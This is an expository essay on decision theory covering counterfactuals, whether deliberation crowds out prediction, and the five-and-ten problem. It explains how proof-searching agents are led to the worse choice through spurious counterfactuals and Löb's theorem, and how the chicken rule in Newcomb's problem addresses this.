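DeRose calls a conditional like Zack's "deliberationally useless" because it relies on reasoning backwards in time, from Pete's playing to the card that must have led him to play. Krzyżanowska, in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2018), argues that backward reasoning is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a conditional useless. "If Malcolm wants a well-paid job, he should study law" is good advice, though one reaches it by reasoning back from the job to the degree. "If Felix wears that jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything" involves no backward step, but it is useless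 to a timid Felix because wearing the jacket only reveals a confidence he would need to have already. She also denies that useful conditionals must be causal. "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog" helps someone choose a pet, although buying the dog does not make it friendly. She holds that a conditional's usefulness depends on the kind of inference that connects its two halves.

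### Uncertain outcomes and choices as evidence

Bob is unusual in having a definite expectation about each tap. Bonanno also considers someone who feels ill before a party and doesn't know whether he has an infection or just slept badly. He can't assert either "if I go, I will infect people" or "if I go, I won't". His choice still counts as irrational if he believes some other action would turn out better in every environment he considers possible.

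An agent needs probabilities to make finer comparisons, and Bonanno assigns them to environments. Suppose that smoking causes a certain cancer in people with a particular gene, that nobody else gets this cancer, that nonsmokers never get it, and that someone is 70 per cent sure he has the gene. His probability of getting the cancer is 0.7 if he smokes and 0 if he doesn't. He can then weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and pick the action with the higher total. Independence now requires the probability of the gene to be the same whichever action he supposes.

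Bonanno refuses to assign probabilities to whole worlds, because a world includes the person's action and he would then have a probability for his own choice. This also avoids a probabilistic version of vacuous truth. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that he won't smoke must be at least 99 per cent sure that either he won't smoke or he will get cancer, and also at least 99 per cent sure that either he won't smoke or he will stay healthy. So even an agent that considers every action possible can't compare its options by the probabilities of their material conditionals.

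Independence puts Bonanno on the causal side of an old dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Suppose that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good its outcome is likely to be given that one takes it, so it seems to imply that one shouldn't smoke. Under causal decision theory, the correlation is no reason to quit, because quitting wouldn't remove the gene, and Independence excludes the correlation from the start.

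The philosopher Andy Egan devised counterexamples to the causal theory. In one of them, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live among them than die. He also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan says that Paul shouldn't press it, because pressing would be evidence that he is about to kill himself.

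Bonanno disagrees, and tells a longer story to show where such reasoning leads. Paul reviews his life, concludes that he is not a psychopath, and is inclined to press. A friend then tells him about a study in which every psychopath firmly believed that he wasn't one, while only a fraction q of the other people were so sure. If a fraction p of people are psychopaths, the probability that someone with this firm belief is a psychopath is

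p / (p + (1 − p)q).

For example, if p is 1 per cent and q is 5 per cent, Paul's confidence raises the probability that he is a psychopath from 1 to about 17 per cent. Suppose this persuades him not to press. The friend reads on and reports that every psychopath in the study pressed a fake button. Since Paul has decided not to press, he can't be a psychopath, so it is safe to press after all.

Bonanno takes this circle as a strong sign that people should not treat their own beliefs or decisions as evidence while deliberating, though Paul may use the base rate p. Bonanno quotes the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who held that when we regard a choice as free, we regard it as lacking the evidential relevance it would have as mere behaviour. But a circle of this kind need not be a reason to ban such evidence. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as an agent repeatedly revising the probabilities of its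 own actions. Frank Arntzenius uses a similar process, which ends when the probabilities settle, to answer some apparent counterexamples to causal decision theory.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Bonanno defends his first assumption by citing a view shared by several philosophers and economists, that nobody can deliberate about a choice while already knowing how it will turn out. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". The economist Itzhak Gilboa adds that an agent lacks beliefs only about the choice it is making now. I may be quite sure that I won't jump out of the window tomorrow, because that decision belongs, in effect, to another agent.

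In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, meaning that its full beliefs do not rule any of them out. The strong thesis is that the agent should not assign probabilities to its options. Bonanno's assumption about Bob needs only the weak thesis, but Bonanno also refuses to assign probabilities to worlds, which follows the strong thesis.

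Levi's argument for the strong thesis uses a bet. Suppose you prefer a to b, and someone offers a bet that pays a dollar if you choose a. You control the choice, so you would pay any price up to a dollar, then choose a and collect. If the highest price you would pay for a one-dollar bet measures how probable you think an event is, you are certain that you will choose a. By the weak thesis, b is then no longer an option, so there is nothing left for a theory of rational choice to rule out. Levi claims only that an agent can't use such probabilities to work out the value of its options, not that they are incoherent. Wolfgang Spohn similarly argued that they play no role in the decision, since an agent takes the action it likes best, however probable that action is.

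Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that a bet on one's own choice doesn't measure belief, because the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. He is highly confident, for example, that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would still be awake at 5 a.m. He replies to Spohn that some decision theories do use the probabilities of actions, and that such a probability could exist even if it played no role in choosing.

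He also thinks that the strong thesis has strange consequences. Someone deciding between red and white wine with dinner can surely judge red more likely than red followed by port, and both more likely than a glass of petrol, but the thesis rules these judgments out. It also implies that if I think my wife will worry if and only if I go to Iraq, I can't have a probability for her worrying while I decide between Iraq and Italy. And if I had a probability for ordering red wine this morning, I must lose it when I open the menu and regain it when I order, although I learned nothing from opening the menu.

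Most of these examples involve probabilities between 0 and 1, so they don't count against the weak thesis or Bonanno's first assumption. The petrol example is harder for them because, as Hájek says, you may be certain that you won't do something and still be able to do it. If a diner is certain that she won't drink petrol, she doesn't drink it in any world she considers possible, so she believes, as a material conditional, that if she drinks it she will feel wonderful. Bonanno can reply that she isn't deliberating about petrol, or that she ruled it out earlier because of a sensible conditional. But then he needs the remembered conditional to explain why she still shouldn't drink it.

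In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Liu and Price argue that much of this dispute is about words. They say that deliberation crowds out prediction if one defines degrees of belief by betting behaviour, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, but that it is trivial to extend the definition so that deliberation and prediction are compatible.

Bonanno's first assumption would be hard to extend to a program that knows its own text, whether or not it holds for people. Bonanno represents a person's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, so anyone he describes believes everything that follows from their beliefs, including all of mathematics. If A() returns 10, there is no possible world in which it returns 5. Hájek's deliberators avoid this difficulty because they take time to work out what to choose. He cites Stalnaker's remark that someone who already knows every consequence of what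 she believes has no need to figure out what to do. A program with limited powers of proof is closer to Hájek's deliberators, but unless its designer adds a rule to prevent it, the program may prove what it will do before it finishes comparing its options.

### Games in which players know their own moves

Bonanno assumes that Bob is uncertain about his own choice. Epistemic game theory, the study of what players believe about each other, normally assumes the opposite. Its models consist of states, each of which specifies every player's choice and beliefs. Bonanno notes in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a player in these models is never uncertain about her own choice. Every material conditional about a move she doesn't make is then vacuously true.

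The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this matters. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (Player 1's first):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Player 1 has decided to cooperate and believes that Player 2 has too, so she expects a payoff of 2. Whether she has chosen well depends on what she would get by defecting. She believes both "I defect → Player 2 defects", where her payoff from defecting would be 1, and "I defect → Player 2 cooperates", where it would be 3. These material conditionals therefore don't settle whether cooperating was a mistake.

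She needs a subjunctive conditional, which Bonanno supplies with a selection function. For each state and each supposition, the function gives the states she would consider possible if she made that supposition. His simplest model has only two states, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect. In the first state, Player 1 believes that both cooperate. When she supposes that she defects, the function selects the second state, where she gets 1 instead of the 2 she expects from cooperating, so cooperating is rational given her beliefs. If we add a third state, where she defects and Player 2 cooperates, and the function selects that one instead, she would expect 3 from defecting, and cooperating would be irrational.

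The usual verdict that cooperation is irrational therefore depends on the rule that a player's beliefs about the other players' moves must stay the same when she supposes that she makes another move. Aumann's definition of rationality has this rule built in, because it compares a player's moves while holding her beliefs about the others fixed. In 2006, the economist Oliver Board defined rationality with explicit counterfactuals and proved that his definition agrees with Aumann's exactly when such a rule holds.

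Board's counterfactuals describe what a move would cause, but a player acts on what she believes it would cause, and she can be wrong. Bonanno imagines that Player 2 is really a computer programmed to copy Player 1's move. Player 1 would do best to cooperate, but if she believes her opponent will defect whatever she does, it is rational for her to defect. In another of his models, Player 2 would cooperate either way, but Player 1 wrongly believes he would defect if she defected, so she rationally cooperates.

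A player who supposes that she makes a different move may have reason to change her beliefs about her opponent. Suppose she believes that her present move is the best reply to what he will do. If she imagines making another move, she has to either imagine herself acting irrationally or change what she believes about him. Bonanno illustrates the problem with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his level-headed friends went crazy at once.

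Those who insist on the rule argue that the players choose independently, so one player's switch can't change the other's move. But the moves can be correlated without one causing the other. Spohn proposed an equilibrium concept that allows mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the two decisions may have a common cause. Aumann himself accepts that a third player may expect two players who went to the same business school to act alike, without knowing how they will act, and nobody calls this irrational. Bonanno concludes that Player 1's belief that her opponent will do as she does may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational. In the later paper about Bob, however, independence rules out this belief for anyone who is deliberating.

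That restriction is hardest to defend when the players are copies of one program. Two runs of A() always return the same move, so the outcome in which A() defects and its copy cooperates is impossible in the same way as A() = 5. But if A() treats mutual cooperation as possible, independence requires it to treat that outcome as possible too, and to count the payoff of 3 it would get there as a reason to defect.

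## Five dollars or ten: a valid proof that leads to the worse choice

Suppose A() plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program, B(), with the same payoffs as before, and U() returns A()'s payoff. If B() is a copy of A() with a few variables renamed, PA proves that A() = B(). From this and the text of U(), PA then proves "A() = C → U() = 2" and "A() = D → U() = 1", where C means cooperate and D means defect. An agent that chooses by these two material conditionals cooperates, and the payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperating copy does not affect its choice.

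Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in the forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). It collects conditionals about its own action and goes by the best one:

```
A():
    go through all proofs in PA up to a fixed length
    whenever one proves "A() = a → U() = u", write down (a, u)
    return the a that stands next to the highest u
```

This agent is appealing because nobody has to tell it how the outcome depends on its action. Vladimir Nesov observes in *Controlling constant programs* (2010) that a control problem usually comes with an explicit function from the things one can set to the results. Here U() takes no input, so it is a constant, and the agent has to deduce this dependence. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov adds that U() need not contain the agent's own code. It can contain other programs instead, as long as the agent can prove that they return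 the same value it does.

A simpler method would be to replace A() in the text of U() with C, then with D, and compare the results. But someone has to decide which parts of U() to replace. In the discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev points out that this method might replace one copy of the agent and miss another whose text differs slightly, and the agent would then defect against its equivalent. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that trying out whole policies in this way would give the right answers in simple universes, where the payoff depends only on the action. The paper still studies conditionals about A() because they are closer to the reasoning of an agent that can recognise its copies.

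Every conditional that A() writes down has a false antecedent, except those about the action it returns. Slepnev explains that the utility listed for the chosen action is still correct if PA is sound, because A() makes the antecedent true by returning that action. For the same reason, the search can't find a conditional that assigns an action an absurdly high utility. If A() faced a choice between $5 and $10 and found a proof of "A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000", it would return 5 and get 5, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

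A reader replied that nothing comparable holds for the actions the agent rejects, and imagined replacing the proof search with an "evil" source of probabilities for mathematical statements. Suppose the universe pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The evil source assigns 99 per cent probability to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both statements are true when read as material conditionals.

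Gary Drescher had described a harmless version of this mechanism in his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). An agent in a deterministic virtual world works out that it would get some fruit if it moved right and fall off a cliff if it moved left. It moves right, and Drescher says that its reasoning about moving left ensures that it does not do so. The cliff in his example is real, but the evil source makes up the bad outcome, and the agent never finds out because it avoids the action that would test the claim.

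### Nine lines that end in $5

Even an agent that relies only on proofs is not safe from this. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing this out, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The standard illustration is the choice between five and ten dollars, where U() returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5.

Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and stops at the first for which the conditional is provable:

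```
A():
    for each action a:
        for each utility u, in the order fixed for a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                write down (a, u) and go on to the next action
    return the a that stands next to the highest u
```

Suppose the agent tries u = 5 first for the $5 and u = 0 first for the $10. This order looks harmless because PA proves the two sensible conditionals, "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and an agent that found both would take the $10.

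Benson-Tilsen's derivation shows that the agent takes the $5. Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA, and □S again means "S is provable in PA". The two starred lines depend on the search order.

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5. This follows from the text of U().
2. □(A() = 5 → U() = 5). PA can check the proof of line 1, so it proves that there is one.
3. (★) A() finds "A() = 5 → U() = 5".
4. □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 5). This is trivial, and only introduces the supposition that PA proves A() = 5.
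5. □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10). The agent returns only one action.
6. □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0). If the antecedent is provably false, the conditional is provable.
7. (★) □(A() = 5) → A() finds "A() = 10 → U() = 0".
8. □(A() = 5) → A() = 5. By lines 3 and 7, the agent has written 5 next to the $5 and 0 next to the $10, so it takes the $5.
9. A() = 5. This follows from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

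Lines 4 to 8 show only what would follow if PA proved A() = 5. Line 9 removes that assumption. Since PA is sound, the agent does take the $5, and "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is provable. If PA did not prove A() = 5, the agent would find the sensible conditional about the $10 and take the $10, so A() = 5 would be false. If PA does prove it, it is true. Henkin's sentence is likewise true exactly if PA proves it, and in both cases Löb's theorem shows that PA does.

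The agent makes no logical mistake. "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true because the agent does not take the $10. A provable conditional that holds only for this reason is called a spurious counterfactual. The agent declines the $10 because it can prove that taking it brings nothing, and that proof is possible because the agent declines.

### Why PA does not also prove that the agent takes $10

The starred lines move from the existence of a proof to the agent acting on it. Once A() = 5 is provable, so is every conditional that begins "A() = 10 →", including "A() = 10 → U() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000". Line 7 therefore requires a proof in PA that the agent tries 0 first. If the agent tried 1,000,000 first, it would assign that utility to the second option and take the $10, and the derivation would not reach line 8.

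The same argument fails for the $10 bill. Suppose PA proves A() = 10. Then PA also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 0", but the agent never gets to that statement, because it tries u = 5 first and stops there. For the $10, it still tries u = 0 first. To show that the agent passes over this value, PA would have to prove that "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is not provable. But PA can't prove that anything is unprovable, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Benson-Tilsen notes that the argument has to fail somewhere, since PA would be inconsistent if it proved both A() = 5 and A() = 10.

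With a different search order, the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves a general theorem about such agents, which gives a simple rule for this case if ties go to the $10. The agent takes the $5 exactly when the first utility it tries for the $10 is lower than 5 and also lower than the first utility it tries for the $5. Some examples:

| First utility tried for $5 | First utility tried for $10 | The agent takes |
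|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |

The universe is the same in all four rows, and so are the sensible conditionals.

### Ten dollars by default

Demski and Garrabrant use an agent for which the order of the search doesn't matter:

```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of
        "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y"
        with x and y chosen from 0, 5 and 10
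    if one turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5, although the sensible values, x = 5 and y = 10, would lead it to take the $10. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If P is provable, the agent finds a proof with x > y and returns 5. The first half of P is then true because U() returns 5, and the second half because A() does not return 10. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

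Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat a little by having their agent treat the bills differently. It needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. They therefore don't need to assume anything about search order, because any proof with x > y has the same effect, whichever one the agent finds first.

They also stress that the error is stable, so more thinking doesn't correct it. Experience doesn't either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees the result. A person can hold equally strange beliefs without harm. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may think, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind." She still takes the better bill because her strange belief is about the worse one, whereas the agent's is about the better one.

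Demski and Garrabrant argue that a commonly suggested fix, making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, often doesn't help. The agent could have this uncertainty even if it knew its source code perfectly, because it can't know that its hardware will run the code correctly. But an agent that is 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95 per cent. And if it expects to take the other action only through a hardware fault, it can estimate the value of that action, but the estimate is useless because it includes whatever else the fault would do. For example, an agent might always go left because it thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong.

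Slepnev also objects to randomness because of the problems it raises with copies. Suppose the agent and its copy each have a small chance of acting at random. If a single random variable controls both, whoever wrote the universe program has in effect told the agent where its copy is, which the agent was supposed to work out by itself. If each has its own variable, a random change in the agent's action is no evidence that the copy's action changed, and the agent still faces the logical question it started with.

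### Money-maximisers and false antecedents

People often state the five-and-ten problem informally, and the informal versions contain different mistakes. LessWrong's wiki page *5-and-10* gives two such versions. One is roughly: "Suppose I take the $5. I am a money-maximiser, so if I do that, $5 must be more than $10. So I should take the $5."

This speaker rejects arithmetic to keep his belief that he maximises money. He reasons backward, as Zack does when he infers from Pete's playing which card Pete must hold. PA proves that 5 is less than 10, so if "I take the $5" and "I maximise money" together imply that 5 is more than 10, the conclusion in PA would instead be that one of the two is false. The Löbian derivation uses only the text of the two programs, so it doesn't need the premise that the agent maximises money.

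Adding the premise as an axiom leads to a contradiction, even though it seems true of a well-designed agent. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post proposed such an axiom: if "A() = a → U() = u" and "A() = b → U() = v" both hold, and u is greater than v, then A() ≠ b. Another commenter derived the contradiction, which goes as follows for the two bills. The sensible conditionals and the axiom imply that A() ≠ 5. It follows vacuously that A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000. A million is more than 10, so the axiom also implies that A() ≠ 10, and the agent has no action left. So no agent can choose the action with the best material conditional if every true conditional counts. Slepnev's agent considers only the conditionals it has found proofs of.

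In the wiki's other version, which some call the heavy ghost problem, the algorithm reasons that it will never take the $5 because it prefers $10. "I take the $5" is then false, and a false statement implies anything, including that taking the $5 yields enormous utility, so the algorithm takes the $5.

Here the spurious conditional overrates the $5, whereas in the Löbian derivation it underrates the $10. A sound proof system rules out the overrating version, because the algorithm would have to prove that it won't take the $5 and then take it. The overrating argument fails at the step "I will never take the $5". To prove this, the agent would have to know that it won't find a proof of some higher utility for the $5, and, as Slepnev explains in the same discussion, that amounts to assuming that its own proof system is consistent. Soundness doesn't rule out underrating an action, because the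 agent then doesn't take that action and the conditional stays true.

### The proof supplier

Slepnev's construction from 2012 removes the search from the agent and gives it to a separate program, Q(). The agent receives a proof and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem for itself. With Slepnev's actions renamed to match the two bills, the programs are:

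```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 5, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
        return a
    otherwise, solve the problem by other means
```

Slepnev first tried making the proof P about A(P). This couldn't work, because P would have to be long enough to contain statements about itself. A short program Q that generates the proof avoids this problem, because the proof can refer to Q() instead of writing itself out.

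Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 5 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 5 → U() ≤ 5", a formalization, using material conditionals, of the claim that no other choice yields more than $5. Q() searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns it. Suppose X is provable. Then Q() finds a proof, A() checks it and returns 5, and U() returns 5. That makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. So if X is provable, X is true. Since the proof system can carry out this reasoning, X is provable by Löb's theorem. Q() therefore returns a valid proof of X, and the agent takes the $5.

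The text of U() also gives a direct proof that the $10 is best, but Q() ignores it. Nesov comments that this is the only difference between Q() and an ordinary proof search, which accepts any proof of the right form. The proof Q() finds is valid, because its persistent search for a single sentence is enough to make that sentence provable. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't safely rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, since valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

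### Shorter proofs and longer searches

Slepnev worries that a designer might build a badly behaved proof search like Q() by accident. Suppose U() carries out a long calculation before it returns 10. The proof that the $10 is best has to follow that calculation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof for the $5 stays about as long as it was, because it can ignore the branch that the agent never takes. A designer who has the agent first consider actions that are likely to have short proofs may therefore lead it to a spurious one.

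A proof's length doesn't show that it leads to a bad choice, either. If the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, the $5 is the better choice, and the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof.

Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion about an agent that looks for the shortest proofs first and takes whichever action comes out better. In the simple universe it takes the $10, because the sensible conditionals have very short proofs. But one can replace the universe with a program that provably pays the same and is harder to predict. Spurious proofs don't get much longer, and eventually the shortest proof is a spurious one that bypasses the complicated part.

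In 2012, the LessWrong user orthonormal asked whether someone could write a universe that was sure to mislead an agent that searches proofs in order of length, and Slepnev said he didn't know. Another user, gRR, tried several universes that contain their own proof search. One of them searches for a proof that action 1 is best and, if it finds one, pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. By Löb's theorem, it always finds one. But gRR withdrew the example because this holds whatever agent plays, so action 1 really is the best choice and an agent that takes it hasn't been misled.

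Limiting the length of proofs doesn't solve the problem in general, but it can work in particular cases. Slepnev's 2010 agent searches every proof up to a length limit and assigns each action the highest utility it finds for it. If the limit is high enough to include the proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10", the agent assigns 10 to taking the $10. A spurious proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0" does no harm, because the agent uses the higher utility. It can't find a proof that taking the $5 yields more than 10, because it would then take the $5 and get only $5, and PA would have proved a falsehood, so it takes the $10.

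All this depends on the limit being high enough. For any limit chosen in advance, a long enough calculation in the $10 branch can make the proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10" too long to find, and the agent may then have only "A() = 5 → U() = 5". A high limit is instead a problem for Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which takes the $10 if it stops searching early but the $5 if it searches for long enough. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the limit a "magic constant" because it can't be derived from the universe program alone.

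In Slepnev's post on an agent without proof limits, the agent sets its own limit. It stops when it has a conditional for every action, then uses the length of the proofs it has found to decide how much longer to check them, with the help of the chicken rule. Slepnev shows that this works in the simple universe but expects it to fail where the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the honest ones. A bigger problem, named in the post on the halting oracle, is that nobody can say exactly how a "silly" counterfactual differs from a "serious" one.

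## Newcomb's problem with a provability oracle: the chicken rule

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either the second of two boxes or both. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor makes its forecast and fills the boxes before the player chooses.

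The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and people still disagree about it. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the player does now can change their contents, and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the second alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the second box, because players who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

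In his 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev writes the problem as a universe program:

```
U():
    box1 = 1,000
    box2 = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1, return box2
    otherwise, return box1 + box2
```

Here A() = 1 means taking only the second box, and A() = 2 means taking both. The line that fills box2 contains the prediction, and the last two lines contain the choice. Both call the same deterministic program, so the prediction is always right. The agent can't take both boxes and find the million, because A() would have to return both 1 and 2.

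The text of U() implies that A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. An agent that finds these two conditionals takes one box. But as Vladimir Nesov explains in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), it could find "A() = 1 → U() = 0" first. It would then take both boxes, which would make that conditional vacuously true, as in the five-and-ten problem.

### Doing what one provably won't do

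Slepnev and Nesov's agent has a first step that prevents this:

```
A():
    1. for each action a:
           if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a at once
    2. for each action a:
           find a u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
           if there is none, break down and cry
    3. return the a with the highest u
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes it, and PA has proved a falsehood. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the discussion of the post, Nesov says that he worked out the rule earlier that year, as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

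The agent needs to know whether a proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can always determine. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, which can determine whether a given ordinary program halts. The agent uses it as a provability oracle. To learn whether PA proves a statement, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches through all possible proofs and halts if it finds a proof of that statement.

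One reader pointed out that such an oracle can't answer questions about programs that consult it, as A() does. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about the proof search, which never consults the oracle. The search does look for proofs of statements about A(), so the proof system needs some assumptions about the oracle. Weak assumptions seem to be enough, for example that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

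This agent can't be built because it needs an oracle, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* accepts this, since a definition of what it means to choose the best policy doesn't have to be a practical algorithm. The oracle is also useful because it may prevent PA from proving what A() returns. PA can prove what an ordinary program without input returns, but it can't work out the result of a computation that depends on the oracle's answers.

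### Why the agent takes one box

The first of the two lemmas in Slepnev's argument is that PA proves both sensible conditionals. If A() = 1, then box2 is 1,000,000, and U() returns it. If A() = 2, then box2 is 0, and U() returns 1,000 + 0. These steps use only the text of U() and would work for any agent that returns 1 or 2.

The second lemma is that PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". It also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000", and U() can't return both numbers, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. In step 1, the agent would then return an action that PA proves it does not return. PA would therefore have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if PA is sound. The same argument works for A() = 2.

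The agent therefore never returns anything in step 1. In step 2 it finds 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and nothing else. In step 3 it takes one box, and U() returns 1,000,000.

Only the second lemma relies on soundness. Slepnev first wrote that a proof of A() ≠ 1 would make the proof system inconsistent, but readers objected that such a proof would only make the system unsound. The system would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the agent returns 1.

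The difference can cost the agent money. Suppose it uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is a consistent theory, and checks action 1 first. The theory proves that it is itself inconsistent, and therefore that it proves A() ≠ 1. So it proves that the agent returns 1 in step 1, and hence that A() ≠ 2. But the theory is in fact consistent, and since it proves A() = 1, it does not prove A() ≠ 1. The agent therefore passes over action 1, finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and takes both boxes, which gives it only $1,000.

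A reader of the post suggested replacing step 1 with a rule that the agent skips any action it provably won't take. Nesov called the result fatalist decision-making, because if the proof system proves A() = 2, the agent takes both boxes without comparing any payoffs. Such an agent asks "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?" instead of asking what it should do.

### Optimal according to PA

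Another reader asked why all this was necessary, since a program that always returns 1 also gets the million. Slepnev answered that his agent works in many universes and, like his 2010 agent, can find copies of itself in them.

Slepnev mainly wanted to define the best action in a deterministic universe. With the chicken rule and a sound proof system, each action has at most one provable utility, so the agent always takes the action that PA proves to be best, if there is one. The rule also enforces Bonanno's assumption that every action remains possible for the person deliberating. For each action available to the agent, PA stays consistent when one adds the axiom that the agent takes it, which is not the case for an ordinary program.

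Nesov at first thought this might solve a long-standing problem, since it yields a consistent theory of what would follow from each action. He soon found it less interesting, because one could get much the same result by replacing every occurrence of the agent in the universe with an equivalent program that PA can't understand. But anyone able to find all those occurrences has already worked out how the universe depends on the agent, which was the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

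This kind of optimality is relative to the proof system, and it requires a provable utility for every action. If one is missing, the agent "breaks down and cries". Slepnev grants that it is easy to write a universe in which this happens. He hopes the agent copes with roughly the "fair" problems, where the utility depends only on the action, but admits he has no strong argument for this. An unfair universe might reward agents for having particular source code, whatever they return, and one can design such a universe to punish any given decision theory. Some unfair problems are less contrived, such as those one reader mentioned, where the payoff falls as the agent spends more time or energy on its decision.

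A possible repair is to assign utility 0 to any action without a provable utility. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal. Missing utilities often arise in games between players who are not alike, and he had no good solution for those cases.

### Different players and weaker predictors

In 2013, a LessWrong user considered two of Slepnev's agents, A() and B(), in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They differ only in step 1, where A() first checks whether it provably won't defect and B() first checks whether it provably won't cooperate. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but A() breaks down when they play each other.

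The explanation again uses the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA. In this theory PA proves everything, so each player immediately does whatever it checks first. A() defects and gets 3, while B() cooperates and gets 0. The theory is consistent and includes every theorem of PA, so PA can't prove anything that conflicts with this outcome. If PA proves a utility for A() defecting, it must be 3, and if it proves one for B() cooperating, it must be 0. B() won't cooperate for 0, since a defector gets at least 1, so A() can't really get 3. If PA proved "A() = D → U() = 3" and also some utility for cooperating, A() would defect, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So A() never has a proven utility for both actions.

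Newcomb's problem poses a different difficulty if the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can then simulate the predictor and learn what is in the boxes. Once it treats their contents as settled, it takes both boxes, because that yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. A predictor that foresees this leaves the second box empty.

Nesov proposed extending the chicken rule to the predictor's move. The predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent spends a limited number of steps looking for a proof that the predictor has forecast one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. That would make the forecast wrong, and a forecast of one-boxing is always correct, so the agent can't find such a proof. With the forecast still unproven, the agent may be simple enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, and the predictor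 might then forecast one-boxing and the agent might take one box. Nesov left proving this as an open problem. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable, and Nesov replied that he was not proposing a complete decision procedure.

### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen's agent has no chicken rule. It records the first provable utility it finds for each action. Benson-Tilsen's theorem predicts the agent's choice from two numbers for each action: the true utility, which the action would yield, and the utility the agent tries first.

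The theorem assumes a known universe with finitely many actions, a utility that depends only on the action, and a PA proof of the correct conditional for each action. For each action, the agent then records either the true utility or the first one it tries. It can't search past the true utility, because PA proves the conditional for that utility. If it stops earlier, at a different utility, PA proves conditionals that assign two different utilities to the same action, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take that action. Every conditional about the action is then provable, including the first one the agent tries, so the agent must have stopped at the first.

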